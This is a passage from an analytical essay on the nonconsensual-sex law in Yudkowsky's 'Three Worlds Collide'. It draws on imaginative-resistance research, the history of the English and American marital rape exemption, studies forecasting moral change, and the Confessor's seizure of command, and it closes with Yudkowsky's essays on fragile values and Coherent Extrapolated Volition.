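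Students who personally disagreed with Zeus found the claim harder to accept (a correlation of 0.50, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one) and harder to imagine (0.39). Among the 33 students who were asked how well they knew Greek mythology, those who knew it better found the claim easier to accept (0.52) and to imagine (0.54). The researchers suggest that these readers are used to stories in which a god's command makes something right. However, correlations alone don't establish the cause, and students' knowledge was measured with only one question.

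In the second study, an experiment, thirty people recruited online each read two short stories in which a mother hands over her newborn girl for sacrifice to bring back the light. One was presented as an excerpt from a police procedural set in Texas in 2010, the other as an Aztec creation myth. Readers accepted that both mothers *believed* they were doing right, with average ratings of 5.60 and 5.93 out of 7. They were less willing to accept that the mother actually did right in the world of the story, with averages of 3.03 for the police procedural and 4.17 for the myth. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large between the two stories (p = 0.002).

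The effect is clear, but it moved readers only from disagreement to about the midpoint of the scale. Answers to the myth also varied widely, so many readers still disagreed. The stories may differ in more than genre, and readers may have applied the same morals to what they took to be different facts. In a creation myth, the sacrifice might really renew the sun, whereas readers familiar with police dramas will assume that the Texan preacher is deluded.

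*Imaginative Thought* reports a similar response when researchers asked people to imagine circumstances in which a wrong act would be acceptable. In one case, the act was directed at a Muslim passenger. Participants supposed that the passenger had been rude, so the act had nothing to do with his religion, or that he had been threatening, so the act protected others. They seldom refused the task, but they also seldom proposed a world with very different norms.

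In any genre, what characters believe can differ from what is true in the story. *Emotion in Imaginative Resistance* (Campbell, Kidder and colleagues, 2021) reports three studies with 176, 167 and 210 participants. People readily imagined that someone who did harm thought it acceptable, but they resisted the idea that it *was* acceptable in the world of the story, even when the author said so. Resistance was strongest in people who felt worse when they imagined the harm, and it appeared for emotional harm as well as killing.

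### What the praise of Akon's generation asks for

None of this research discusses *Three Worlds Collide*, so applying it to the novella requires inference. Part four seems like it should cause little resistance, because Akon thinks the law is harmless, readers can easily believe that he thinks so, and the narrator never says he is right.

But Black suspects that readers of real fiction mostly react to what they think a story endorses. She spent hours looking for short passages of fiction that state outright that something immoral is right, and found only one explicit enough, in Haruki Murakami's *1Q84*. If she is right, the narrator's silence protects Yudkowsky less than it seems to, and readers will look for his opinion in whatever the story presents as good.

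Shortly before he brings up the law, the Confessor calls Akon's people "the beautiful and shining children", praising them for their horror at ancient Earth. A reader can share that admiration and still think the law is a disgrace, just as people often admire someone who holds one appalling opinion.

Later in his speech, after using the law to show why the ancients can't lead, he hopes they can become "almost as delighted as you". The character most like the reader is shocked, blames his own past for the shock, and steps aside. Readers don't have to approve of the law to accept the scene, but the scene encourages them to think their horror may be a defect in themselves. That is too much to expect when the story says so little about the law, and many of the objections make sense as refusals to see the horror that way.

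In his note at the end of the chapter, Yudkowsky addresses Gendler's worry directly by telling readers not to accept the law outside the story. But the passage works as an argument about moral change only if readers come to suspect that their own certainties may look as quaint to their descendants as the ancients' did to Akon. They have to suspect this even of the belief that Yudkowsky affirms in the note. Readers can reject the law and still hold that suspicion, but a reader who feels pushed in two directions isn't simply misreading.

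The wording also affects whether readers resist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bradford Skow argues that readers resist a story's moral judgement only when they notice that there is a question about it. In the 1959 children's novel *My Side of the Mountain*, a fourteen-year-old boy runs away to live in a hollow tree. His father eventually visits, admires the arrangement and goes home without him. Skow didn't think to object when he first read it. Readers may likewise take the Lord Pilot's groping of the Lady Sensory as slapstick and not think to object. The Confessor's use of the word "rape" makes the moral question hard to miss.

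Many of the interpretations readers proposed, such as the security robots and the "tickle fight", follow the pattern in *Imaginative Thought* by changing the facts until present-day morals would permit the law. Yudkowsky had warned his readers against fitting something weird into "an existing framework of normality", but on Walton's view they had no alternative, because if sex is wrong when someone refuses it, no author can describe a world in which it isn't. Readers can then only interpret the story as one in which nobody is really refusing.

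Readers' resistance is no better evidence of whether the law is wrong than their shock was, because people resist whatever contradicts their existing morals, whether sound or mistaken.

Some reviewers drew conclusions about Yudkowsky's character. Sabo and Giner-Sorolla (2017), in *Imagining wrong*, offer a possible reason. In five experiments, they tested whether people condemn an act less when someone only imagines it or watches it in a film. A fictional setting softened judgements of harmful acts more than judgements of abnormal acts involving the body, because people treat imagining such abnormal acts as a sign of bad character. Rape is plainly a harm, but Akon talks about it as a taste and doesn't mention injury. This could lead readers to ask what sort of person would think of it. However, the experiments tested judgements of people who imagine or watch such acts, not of novelists.

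### Whether science fiction helps

Science fiction should make readers more flexible, because they expect its worlds to differ from ours. *The Content-Dependence of Imaginative Resistance*, by Kim, Kneer and Stuart, argues that resistance depends on how weird a claim is, not on whether it is a moral claim. If so, practice with weird claims might also help readers imagine that Akon's law is right.

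The evidence that science fiction increases moral imagination is thin. *Does Being Exposed to Science Fiction Affect Your Moral Imagination and Creativity* (Bisk, 2025) summarizes an experiment in which Jessica Black and Jennifer Barnes had 221 participants watch either science fiction or realistic television. The two groups didn't differ overall in moral imagination afterwards. Among those who watched science fiction, the more engaged viewers showed more moral imagination, but imaginative people may find science fiction more engaging.

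The genre also gives authors more freedom with physics than with ethics. *People are curious about immoral and morally ambiguous others* points out that popular fictional worlds often break physical laws but keep moral rules close to ours. A reader who has learned to expect faster-than-light travel may still expect loyalty to be good and betrayal bad.

Eating conscious children is at least as bad as anything Akon's law could permit, yet Peter Watts could cheerfully praise the alien Babyeaters' morality, and readers found it easy to discuss. One reason is that the human characters are as horrified as the reader. *Real Moral Options and Imaginative Resistance* (2026) proposes another: people resist an immoral outlook more when it seems a "live option", one that people around them could really adopt. This would explain why readers tolerate the ethics of the *Iliad* but balk at a contemporary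 novel that justifies racism. It may also explain why they resist Akon's law more than the Babyeaters' morality, since many people have met someone who makes light of a sexual refusal but don't fear that their neighbours will start eating children.

### *The Forever War*

If resistance depends on which outlooks seem like real options to readers, it should change as their societies change. Franzén argues in *A Sensibilist Explanation of Imaginative Resistance* that our actual feelings determine which moral claims we accept as true, even inside a story. This is another reason to expect change, since a generation with different feelings should accept different stories.

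In 2009, a commenter on part four brought up Joe Haldeman's novel *The Forever War* (1974). Its hero, William Mandella, has outlived the morals he grew up with, as the Confessor has. He fights a war among distant stars, and because he travels at close to the speed of light, he ages a few years while centuries pass on Earth. When he returns, governments have encouraged homosexuality to hold down the population. Later still, almost everyone is gay, and the soldiers under his command find his attraction to women odd.

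Haldeman published *The Forever War* when most American states still had laws against gay sex. Its future, in which homosexuality is the norm, presumably unsettled many of his first readers and probably unsettles fewer now. Some readers today may be more bothered by the idea that a government could turn people gay, or by how strange Mandella finds the result.

The commenter was thinking of a different detail, which is that custom and law in Mandella's army require soldiers to agree to any request for sex. Formally this is the opposite of Akon's law, which does not require consent at all, but under both a refusal has no force. Haldeman mentions the rule in passing, as part of barracks life. A reader today might well pass over the gay soldiers and be struck by the rule instead.

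No survey of readers supports this guess, but it suggests that readers may get used to some of a story's shocks and not others. A reader could come to accept Haldeman's gay majority by seeing that the soldiers' relationships wronged nobody. Akon's law may never become easier to accept in that way if it allows people to ignore a refusal.

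## Whether real moral change looks like this

Nearly everyone who read part four in 2009 had been alive when real societies permitted something close to what shocked them in the story. Until 1991, a husband in England could generally force sex on his wife without committing rape, and a similar rule survived in parts of the United States until 1993. So fairly decent people have lived comfortably under such a law, but it is much harder to find a society that moved towards one and is now admired for it.

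### The marital exemption

Lawyers trace the English rule to Sir Matthew Hale, a chief justice who died in 1676. In a treatise printed sixty years later, he wrote that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife, because in marrying him she had given a consent "which she cannot retract". The House of Lords, in *R v R* (1991), found no similar statement in any earlier English commentator. Textbooks repeated Hale's view, but no court examined it in a reported case for more than 150 years.

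Courts narrowed the marital rape exemption before they abandoned it. English judges came to accept that a court order or an agreement between the spouses could end the wife's supposed consent. In the 1980s, Scottish judges sitting alone held that the exemption did not cover couples living apart. In 1989 Scotland's highest criminal court held that if the exemption had ever been part of Scots law, it no longer was.

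The decisive English case began that October, when a woman took her son to her parents' house and left her husband a letter saying she meant to seek a divorce. Three weeks later he forced his way in and tried to force sex on her. The trial judge accepted that marriage implied a general consent to sex, but ruled that she had withdrawn it by leaving and making her wishes clear. The husband pleaded guilty to attempted rape, was sentenced to three years in prison, and appealed. The Court of Appeal dismissed his appeal in March 1991. According to *Notable cases 6 R v R* (2019), the Lord Chief Justice added that the husband would have lost even under Hale's rule, because his wife had made it plain that the marriage was over. If the court had relied on that ground alone, the ruling would not have helped wives who still lived with their husbands.

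Meanwhile, other judges were reaching conflicting decisions, which Casemine lists. One rejected the exemption outright. Another held that Parliament had preserved it in 1976 by defining rape as "unlawful" intercourse without consent, where "unlawful" meant outside marriage. A third kept the exemption but made an exception for wives with a family protection order. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, settled the conflict on 23 October 1991. According to *H has no right to sexual intercourse with W*, it ruled that the word "unlawful" added nothing to the definition and that a husband could be prosecuted for raping his wife. The Times reported on its front page, in *Marital rape ruled illegal by law lords* (1991), that the five judges had been unanimous.

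American states changed their laws one at a time. Nebraska abolished its marital rape exemption in 1976, and New York's highest court struck down New York's in 1984. By July 1993 every state treated at least some rape within marriage as a crime, though many still treated husbands more leniently. Minnesota did not repeal until 2019 a defence that could protect a man whose wife had been unable to consent.

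The exemption overrode a wife's refusal rather than just setting a loose default, since Hale held that her "no" had no legal effect. Franklin lived under that rule. It shows that a society with much to admire can have a terrible law for centuries and hardly notice, which is one of the possibilities the novella leaves open. But here the shocking society is in the past, and the law moved towards consent. Hale also relied on the fiction that a wife had already consented, rather than claiming that her consent was unimportant, while Akon says "nonconsensual" without embarrassment.

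The judges' reasons matter as much as the result. Lord Keith, who gave the leading speech, said of Hale's idea that "any reasonable person must regard that conception as quite unacceptable". Taken alone, this shows only that opinion had changed, and Akon's government could have said the same of its own reform. The Scottish judges, whom Lord Keith quoted at length, had a better argument. The law already forbade assault, and the husband's immunity was an exception based on a wife's duty to obey her husband in all things, so the exception lost its justification once the law stopped requiring her obedience.

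### Whether accepted changes extend rights

One reader of the novella objected that when we do things that would have offended our ancestors, we are mostly allowing people more rights. The end of the marital exemption, votes for women and the abolition of slavery all fit that description. But each change also took something away from somebody. *R v R* removed an immunity that husbands had held for two and a half centuries, and abolition ended a form of legal property. A supporter of Akon's law could say that it also extends a right, the right to initiate sex without permission.

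The objection is stronger if it specifies whose rights grew. In these cases, the law took power from the person acting and protected the person acted upon. The more permissive changes, such as legal contraception and gay sex, mostly concern what willing adults do. Gallup's *Trends in U.S. Adults' Acceptance of Moral and Values Behaviors* shows the same division in American opinion between 2001 and 2025. Acceptance of divorce, sex between unmarried people and gay relations rose a good deal. Acceptance of married people having affairs, which usually wrong somebody who hasn't agreed, went from 7% to 8%. Acceptance of medical testing on animals fell from almost two thirds of respondents to under half. A society that followed these trends for five centuries might shock us by what it allowed willing people to do, or by how much it forbade people to do to animals, but it would be unlikely to arrive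 at Akon's law.

There are serious counterexamples, though. Slavery had nearly died out in north-western Europe by the end of the Middle Ages, and people from the same countries then built an enormous slave system in the Americas. In 1907 Indiana legalized the compulsory sterilization of people whom officials considered unfit to have children. More than half the states followed, and the Supreme Court approved the practice in 1927. Many supporters were educated reformers who thought it was modern and humane.

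The sterilization laws are probably the closest real parallel to the novella, because an optimistic society removed people's right to refuse something done to their bodies and regarded this as progress. They make it easier to believe that Akon's society could pass its law, but not that the law might be good, since hardly anyone now defends the sterilization laws.

### Which opinions gain ground

Some researchers have tried to predict moral change. Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development* describes a 2019 study, led by Pontus Strimling, that compared a mathematical model with more than forty years of opinion polls on 74 issues. Opinions that people could defend by appealing to fairness or the avoidance of harm gained support, and those more strongly tied to these concerns gained it faster. Opinions that rested on loyalty, authority, purity or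 religion sometimes gained support for a while but lost it in the long run.

The proposed explanation is that liberals and conservatives both respond to arguments about harm and fairness, while arguments about authority or purity move mainly conservatives. When people talk, more of them should therefore switch to the side with the widely accepted arguments than away from it. To measure this "argument advantage", researchers ask people which kinds of argument support each side of a question. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2022), in *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?*, counted four kinds: harm, violence, fairness and liberty. If someone thinks that harm and fairness support "yes" and only liberty supports "no", the advantage of "yes" is 2/4 − 1/4 = 0.25. The researchers then average these scores. Liberals and conservatives gave very similar scores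 (a correlation of 0.92), so the measure doesn't just reflect which side people are on.

Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, turned the theory into forecasts. They assumed that

log-odds of future support = log-odds of present support + rate × time,

where the log-odds of a share *y* is log(*y*/(1 − *y*)), which keeps every forecast between 0 and 100%. The rate depends on the argument advantage. They compared this method with extending each opinion's past trend and with assuming no change. The typical errors below are the square roots of their mean squared errors, in percentage points:

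| Forecasting method | 2010 to 2018, 63 opinions | 2018 to 2021, 60 opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Argument advantage | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| Past trend | 5.3 | 5.4 |
| No change | 6.7 | 5.7 |

The first column covers past changes, most of which happened before people rated the arguments. The second is a forecast registered in advance, and it had modest success. It predicted the direction of change correctly for 68% of opinions, compared with 50% for guessing, and explained 13% of the variation in how far they moved. The murder of George Floyd and the attack on the US Capitol had disturbed some of the opinions, and the pandemic had changed how the survey was done. Leaving out 14 questions connected with the murder or the attack raised the figures to 76% and 39%, but the researchers hadn't planned this in advance.

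On this theory, support for Akon's law should shrink wherever people discuss it freely, because its opponents can appeal to harm, fairness and liberty, while its supporters can offer little except excitement. The law could gain support if something had removed most of the harm, since its opponents would then seem to have only arguments from purity. Akon sees the debate this way. The Confessor's "memory of disaster" is an argument from harm, but Akon hears only prudery. Their conversation is a rather convincing account of how such an argument could lose its force, but the argument from liberty would survive.

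The theory has limits when applied to a span of five centuries. Mälardalen University's *Mathematical models show that we are moving towards a more liberal world* reports almost identical trends in the United States and England, but these are two rich democracies over a few decades. Strimling told Nautilus that the process can't work unless people discuss the issues. *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* describes American opinion as moving consistently in the liberal direction with few exceptions, but more recent polls are less uniform. According to Gallup (2026), support for same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2022, then fell to 65% by May 2026. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* found that acceptance of having a baby outside marriage fell from 67% to 58% in a year, and that acceptance of birth control was at a record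 low of 83%. A few years of decline may turn out to be a pause, but they are a reason not to treat the trend as inevitable.

### How change looks to people living through it

The ancients thought that the future had gone wrong, and most people seem to think the same of their own time. *The illusion of moral decline* (Mastroianni and Gilbert, 2023) collected 177 survey questions that pollsters had put to 220,772 Americans between 1949 and 2019. On 84% of them, most respondents said that morals had declined, as they did on 86% of the questions asked in 59 other countries.

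Yet people's reports of how others currently behave hardly changed. Mastroianni and Gilbert found 107 repeated survey questions about this, such as whether others had treated the respondent with respect the day before. About 4.5 million Americans answered them between 1965 and 2020, and the year of the survey explained on average less than 0.3% of the variation in their answers. Mastroianni and Gilbert concluded that the decline is an illusion. They suggest that people notice bad news about strangers in the present, while their bad memories of the past fade faster than the good ones. In one of their experiments, participants rated how kind, honest, nice and good people were in various years, on a scale from 1 to 7, and saw a decline only after their own birth. The average rating was 5.05 for forty years before the participant's birth, 5.13 for the year of birth and 4.27 for 2021.

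The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?*, criticized the statistics. The share of Americans who think most people can be trusted fell from about 45% to 30% over fifty years, but the year of the survey explains only 0.8% of the variation in answers. A steady fall of 0.15 gives the yearly averages a variance of 0.15²/12 ≈ 0.0019, which is 0.8% of the variance of individual yes-or-no answers, about 0.375 × 0.625 ≈ 0.234. People who answer in the same year differ so much that even a large fall in the average looks negligible by this measure. *Bad to worse?* (2026) points out that the 177 questions use more than 70 different wordings, and that answers clearly became more negative on one that pollsters repeated often, about satisfaction with the country's morals and ethics. So Americans may not have complained at a constant rate.

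Alexander's other criticism is more relevant to the novella. He counted no questions about sex, marriage, religion, drugs or patriotism among the measures of actual behaviour. Someone born in 1940 may have learned that morality meant going to church and waiting until marriage to have sex. By that standard the country did get worse, because later generations stopped trying to meet it. Each generation could then be reporting a real change in moral standards and calling it decline. The Roman historian Livy, whom Mastroianni and Gilbert quote as an early example of the illusion, admired ancestors whose law reportedly let a husband kill his wife if he caught her drinking.

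Neither explanation quite fits the Confessor. He doesn't remember the past fondly, he thinks the young are kinder than his own generation was, and his complaint was about one law. Alexander's account comes closer, since the ancients were judging the law by the standards of their youth, but knowing that isn't enough to decide whether those standards were good.

People may also misjudge how much they will change. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 how much their personalities, values and preferences had changed in the past ten years or would change in the next ten. At every age, people reported more change over the past decade than they expected over the next. As 80,000 Hours' *We change more than we expect* explains, the study compared the predictions of 18-year-olds with the memories of 28-year-olds, and so on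 up the ages; it didn't follow anyone over time. The result therefore depends on people accurately remembering how they used to be, and the British Psychological Society pointed out that the researchers cited no data for that assumption.

Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, used a survey that followed 2,390 American adults over time. They found that most people predicted their future satisfaction accurately or expected too much change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020) examined the same data and reached the opposite conclusion, arguing that Harris and Busseri had looked at averages instead of individuals. This matters because if half of a group becomes two points happier and the other half two points less happy, the average doesn't change, but everyone who predicted no change was wrong. Harris and Busseri defended their conclusion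 in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'* (2020). The dispute is about satisfaction, not values. *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, a set of studies that did include basic values, found the illusion's pattern in British participants but not in Chinese ones.

This research gives some support to Yudkowsky's suspicion that people are too confident their present values will last. It doesn't show which values will be abandoned, or whether the new ones will be better.

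### Telling progress from drift

Yudkowsky had worried about that last question six months before the novella. In *Whither Moral Progress?* (2008), he took up a challenge from Subhan, a character in one of his dialogues. If we measure progress only by how much the past differs from us, values that wander at random will seem to have progressed. Suppose a society's values move one step left or right at random every decade. After *n* steps, they are typically √*n* steps from where they began. People looking back would find the values of 100 decades ago about ten steps from their own, those of 25 decades ago about five, and those of four decades ago about two, so history would seem to have been approaching their values all along.

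He could imagine a later civilization deciding that chimpanzees are people and condemning us for how we treated them, so he didn't think we are bound to see ourselves as the peak of moral progress. But being able to imagine this doesn't prove that progress exists. He also didn't accept a definition such as "people helping each other more", since it isn't obvious that everyone helping everyone all the time would be ideal. He asked for evidence that moral change has a direction and for an explanation of how people come to hold new ideals.

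One reader suggested counting reversals, because a random walk should turn back more often than a directed process. The polling research provides a similar test. If opinions wandered at random, past trends wouldn't help forecast them, but extending those trends predicted opinions in 2018 better than assuming no change. The theory of argument advantage also offers a mechanism for directed change. This partly answers Subhan, at least for recent decades, but a steady push can be in a bad direction, and the arguments that persuade most people needn't be the right ones.

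A reader of *[SEQ RERUN] Whither Moral Progress?* proposed that moral change gets its direction from people's wish to be consistent, which comes nearer to a standard. As people get better at abstract reasoning, they notice that they have been treating like cases differently, and our ancestors would mostly have agreed that this needs a justification. The Scottish judges reasoned this way about husbands. *Moral Teleology* makes a larger claim and argues that certain mechanisms consistently drive societies towards moral improvement. Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, think that there are several kinds of moral progress and that none can be reduced to the others. If they are right, a society could improve in one way while getting worse in another, so Akon's could have ended war and still gone wrong about consent.

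A visitor's mixed feelings can't settle the matter. A medieval peasant would find both comfort and horror in ancient Rome, so either history went backwards for a millennium or people simply react this way to a richer society with different beliefs. A commenter on *[SEQ RERUN] Eutopia is Scary* brought up Thomas Carlyle, the Victorian critic of democracy, who would be horrified by the present but not at all surprised, and would say he had warned us.

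A visitor's considered approval would count for more, but it may be hard to get. In a LessWrong discussion, someone imagined telling a nobleman of 500 years ago about modern Western Europe, with its warm water, long lives and decades of peace, and expected it to sound like utopia to him. Another participant asked for one change in culture or norms that the nobleman would approve of, arguing that without one he would see healthy, well-travelled people among whom his own values were practically extinct. Somebody suggested the end of deadly duels, and was told that this meant an elite that no longer cared about its honour. Someone else thought the nobleman didn't have to share our values, as long as he agreed that the benefits outweighed the loss of his. But he could agree to that and still think the norms had changed for the worse.

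Hale is a more promising visitor than the nobleman because he already believed that forcing a woman to have sex was a grave crime. He excused husbands only because he thought a wife's consent was permanent. He might never have given up that belief, but one could argue with him from his own premises, as the Scottish judges in effect did.

Robin Hanson doubts that modern moral change deserves this much trust. In essays since 2024, he has argued that selection used to keep cultures healthy. There were once many small societies, and famine, disease and war weeded out those with harmful customs. Now a few large cultures have partly merged into one worldwide culture, which is rich and peaceful enough to survive its mistakes. Activists also change its norms faster than selection could test them. He therefore thinks norms are likely to drift in harmful directions, and he regards falling birth rates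 as the clearest symptom. Firms escape the problem because there are many of them and the badly run ones fail.

Hanson mainly uses "harmful" to mean bad for a culture's survival, which isn't the same as unjust. Hale's rule lasted through centuries of hardship, but that is no evidence that it was just. Still, Hanson's argument doesn't require valuing survival above everything else, since a culture that dies out can't preserve its good values. The novella's humans are united, rich and at peace, and Hanson would expect odd norms to spread without penalty in those conditions. His account therefore makes Akon's law more plausible than Strimling's does, but as an example of drift.

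### Whether the example has to be plausible

The novella's law is a poor forecast. Over the past half century, law and opinion in the countries where most of its readers live have moved towards protecting the person who refuses, and the arguments that tend to win support that protection. Reversals happen, as the sterilization laws show, and 500 years is long enough for several. A technology that made unwanted sex physically harmless might also weaken the case for prohibition in many people's eyes. The law is still unlikely, and it is even less likely that a society would adopt it after careful thought and be right to do so.

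Yudkowsky could fairly answer that he was illustrating a claim, and an illustration doesn't have to be probable. If the claim is that our descendants will probably hold some values that appal us, it doesn't need the law as an example, because we already hold values that would have appalled our ancestors. The more ambitious claim, that something which appals us this much might be an improvement, depends on the example. An unlikely example would be enough, but it would need reasons that a person from our time could weigh, and Akon gives none.

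The marital exemption would have taught readers a similar humility with fewer drawbacks. It puts them in Akon's position, as people who grew up under a law on consent that their descendants can hardly believe. Yudkowsky's chimpanzee example does the same for the present. If future people condemn us for cruelty to animals, they will be continuing a change already under way, and we understand the accusation well enough to suspect that it is true.

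## Whether the old should overrule the young

The ancients had the money and influence to stop the law on consent, or at least to try seriously, but they held back. By Akon's time they advise and debate but leave the decisions to people born later, under what the Confessor calls "the pact of immortality". The Confessor thinks this is right, and cites the ancients' reaction to the law as his reason. His argument could hold even if the law was bad. If the argument is sound, people who are sure that a later generation has gone wrong should sometimes let it go ahead anyway.

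### Why the ancients held back

The Confessor never states the argument in full, but it seems to go like this:

1. People who lived through great disasters see too much danger in a safer world.
2. The people who must live in a world should decide how to run it, and this world belongs to the young.
3. So the old should advise, and the young should decide.

The claim about fear has some merit. Someone who went hungry as a child may hoard food for life, even when the shops are full. But experience also teaches people about real dangers. Parents who have never seen a child with polio may fear the vaccine more than the disease, and a grandmother who remembers the hospital wards isn't being too cautious when she argues with them. Akon doesn't know why anyone banned nonconsensual sex, so the young may have lost knowledge rather than fear.

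The Confessor treats his memories as a handicap when the subject is consent, but as hard-won knowledge when the subject is what people will tolerate. Soon after saying that the ancients remember too much to lead, he predicts that most people would learn to live with the deaths of the Babyeater children. When Akon objects that this is no longer the Confessor's birth era, the Confessor replies that Akon fails as a rationalist. He could be right both times, but he gives Akon no way to tell when an ancient's memories help and when they mislead.

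The argument that the young should decide because they must live with the result is weakened by the fact that nobody in the novella dies of old age. The ancients must live under the law too, perhaps for thousands of years. That would justify giving them one vote each, like everyone else, but not excluding them. Treating the young as a single group is also misleading. If the law lets one young person override another's refusal, an ancient who opposed it was siding with some of the young against others.

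A better reason for the pact is that people who never die can hold on to power forever. In our world, the opponents of a reform eventually die and their money passes to others. If an ancient's fortune grew 1% a year faster than the economy, its share of the world's wealth would be about 145 times larger after 500 years. A society of immortals therefore has good reason to limit what its oldest members can own and decide, even if their judgement is sound.

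But such limits still allow the old to speak, and the pact seems to have failed in this respect. Advice can replace a veto only if people remember it, and even a conscientious ship's commander hasn't heard of any objections the ancients made to the law at the time.

### What a veto would cost

Suppose the old can veto changes in a society that would otherwise adopt 100 of them, 60 good and 40 bad. The old dislike most new things, so they veto 80% of the good changes and 90% of the bad ones.

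| | Good changes | Bad changes |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted if there is no veto | 60 | 40 |
| Blocked by the old | 48 | 36 |
| Adopted despite the veto | 12 | 4 |

Let *g* be the benefit of an average good change and *b* the harm of an average bad one. The veto pays only if

36 × *b* > 48 × *g*, or *b* > 1.33 × *g*.

For the old's vetoes to be worthwhile, an average bad change would have to do over a third more harm than an average good change does good. The old might never notice if their vetoes did more harm than good, because three quarters of the changes they let through would be good, compared with 60% without their vetoes. Nobody would see the benefits of the good changes they blocked, because those changes would never happen.

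Still, a third more isn't a high bar, and a few very large changes could decide the matter. The veto may be worth having if the 36 blocked changes include compulsory sterilization, but it almost certainly isn't if the 48 include the abolition of slavery. Anyone who thinks Akon's law permits people to ignore a refusal will count the law among the worst of the bad changes.

The result also depends on how well the old can tell good changes from bad. If they vetoed 10% of the 60 good changes and 50% of the 40 bad ones, they would block 6 good changes and 20 bad ones. The veto would then do more good than harm if bad changes were at least a third as harmful as good ones were beneficial. The ancients in the story may be quite discriminating. The Confessor calls them too cautious, which suggests that they would object to nearly everything, but he mentions only one occasion in some five centuries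 when they nearly revolted, and that was over legal rape.

They might also have asked for a delay. Suppose the old can only postpone a change by ten years, and that each change would otherwise last a century. Postponing the 48 good changes loses a tenth of their benefit, equivalent to 4.8 good changes. If ten years of argument persuades people to drop a quarter of the 36 bad ones, society avoids nine completely and a tenth of the harm from the other 27, equivalent to avoiding 11.7 bad changes. The delay would then be worthwhile even if bad changes did only half as much harm as good ones do good. But this result depends on people learning something during the delay.

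### The Confessor takes command

In part seven, the Confessor stops following his own advice. He may use his stunner only on someone who has lost his mind, but he uses it on Akon, who he admits was sane. He explains that Akon was an honest man who would keep his word to the Superhappies, "and that I could not allow". An officer called the Master of Fandom objects that the Confessor is "twice prohibited" from exercising power, presumably as a Confessor and as an ancient. The Confessor replies that such rules exist only in people's minds, and that he isn't steering humanity's future, "just stepping in front of a bullet".

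The officers follow him. When they reach the inhabited system they mean to destroy, a president there demands nine hours to evacuate her planet and threatens to destroy the ship if she doesn't get them. Her own Confessor stuns her. So in the ending Yudkowsky labelled true, a man who said he must never make decisions for humankind makes the largest one in the story, by force. He overthrows Akon, which is roughly what the ancients decided not to do to the government over the law.

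One defence is that the young officers agreed to it. After a pause the Master of Fandom gives way, and nobody tries to wake Akon. But there were only a handful of officers, and nobody asked the fifteen billion people who were about to die, or the rest of humanity. Many people might have preferred the Superhappies' terms, as some of the novella's readers did.

A more promising test is whether people could later undo each change. A parliament can repeal a law whenever enough people come to oppose it, but the Superhappies would have altered people's minds, possibly removing any wish to change back. Under this test, the old might let the young make mistakes and step in only when the results could not be undone. That rule would explain why the Confessor accepted the law but not the aliens' offer, although he never gives it as his reason.

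The difference is smaller than it appears, because repealing the law wouldn't undo what had happened to people while it was in force. A generation that grew up under the law might also see no reason to repeal it. Akon, for example, has never thought of restoring the ban.

The Confessor also dies with the others minutes after the star explodes, so he can't keep the power he has taken. If the ancients had carried out their coup, they would have ruled the people they had defeated, and old age would never have removed them. That difference matters, but it doesn't make the pact secure. Near the end, the Confessor tells his shipmates that the rules of society are "just consensual hallucinations". The young governed because the ancients let them, and he stopped letting them when he thought enough was at stake. The ancients who wanted to overthrow the government presumably thought the law put enough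 at stake too.

### Values that must survive

In *Value is Fragile*, published on 29 January 2009, the day before the novella's first instalment, Yudkowsky argued against giving up control of the future. He claimed that a future would contain almost nothing of worth unless the minds shaping it had inherited human morals and "metamorals" reliably and in detail. By "metamorals" he seems to mean the standards people use to revise their morals. The essay ends: "Let go of the steering wheel, and the Future crashes."

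His main example is boredom. He imagines a mind with nearly every human value except the dislike of repetition, which might find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might enjoy the feeling of discovery without caring whether it had discovered anything. In each case, one missing value would ruin a future that had almost everything else. But he doesn't object to strangeness, and would welcome a civilization whose pleasures he couldn't understand. He thinks people can get improvement rather than random change only by applying some standard of improvement, and that such a standard exists only in human brains.

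An ancient could quote this essay against the law, especially since its short list of things readers would want in a future civilization includes "freely choosing". But Yudkowsky worried mainly about minds that had never held human values, such as a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Akon's people have inherited most of our values. They get bored, joke, love their children and feel sick at cruelty. Yudkowsky also accepted that some losses would not destroy everything of value, so a society could lose its respect for sexual refusal and still be worth a great deal.

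If values are this fragile, though, relying on each generation to pass them on is risky. Suppose there are ten essential values, each with a 99% chance of surviving from one generation to the next. Over twenty generations, or about 500 years, the chance of keeping all ten is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. This assumes that losses are independent and permanent. Yudkowsky expected them to be permanent because nobody would be left who wanted the lost value back. The novella's ancients are an exception, since they still remember what the young have forgotten. That gives the young a strong reason to listen to them, but it doesn't by itself justify a veto.

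One commenter on the essay pointed out that a future could preserve human values and still horrify him, and said he would stay horrified for as long as he pleased. Someone replied that he wouldn't stay horrified for very long if the idea of a weirdtopia is right. The ancients in the story suggest otherwise. Akon is over a hundred and knows the ban only as history, so the ancients have had about a century to adjust, yet they are still trying not to be too shocked.

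### What people would want if they knew more

Neither generation in the story seems fit to judge the law alone, since the old may be too frightened and the young too ignorant. Five years before the story, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed a way to avoid choosing between such judges. It asked what a vastly powerful AI should do if its programmers could give it any goal. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to predict what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wished to be and had grown up further together, rather than follow the programmers' own moral code. The AI would then act on the wishes that agreed.

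Yudkowsky explained the basic idea with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. The diamond is in box B, so although Fred has decided on box A, his *volition*, in Yudkowsky's sense, is box B. Volitions can be nearer to or further from what a person now thinks. A person would accept a short-distance volition as soon as someone explained it, and a medium-distance one after long education and argument. A long-distance volition would make no sense to the person's present self.

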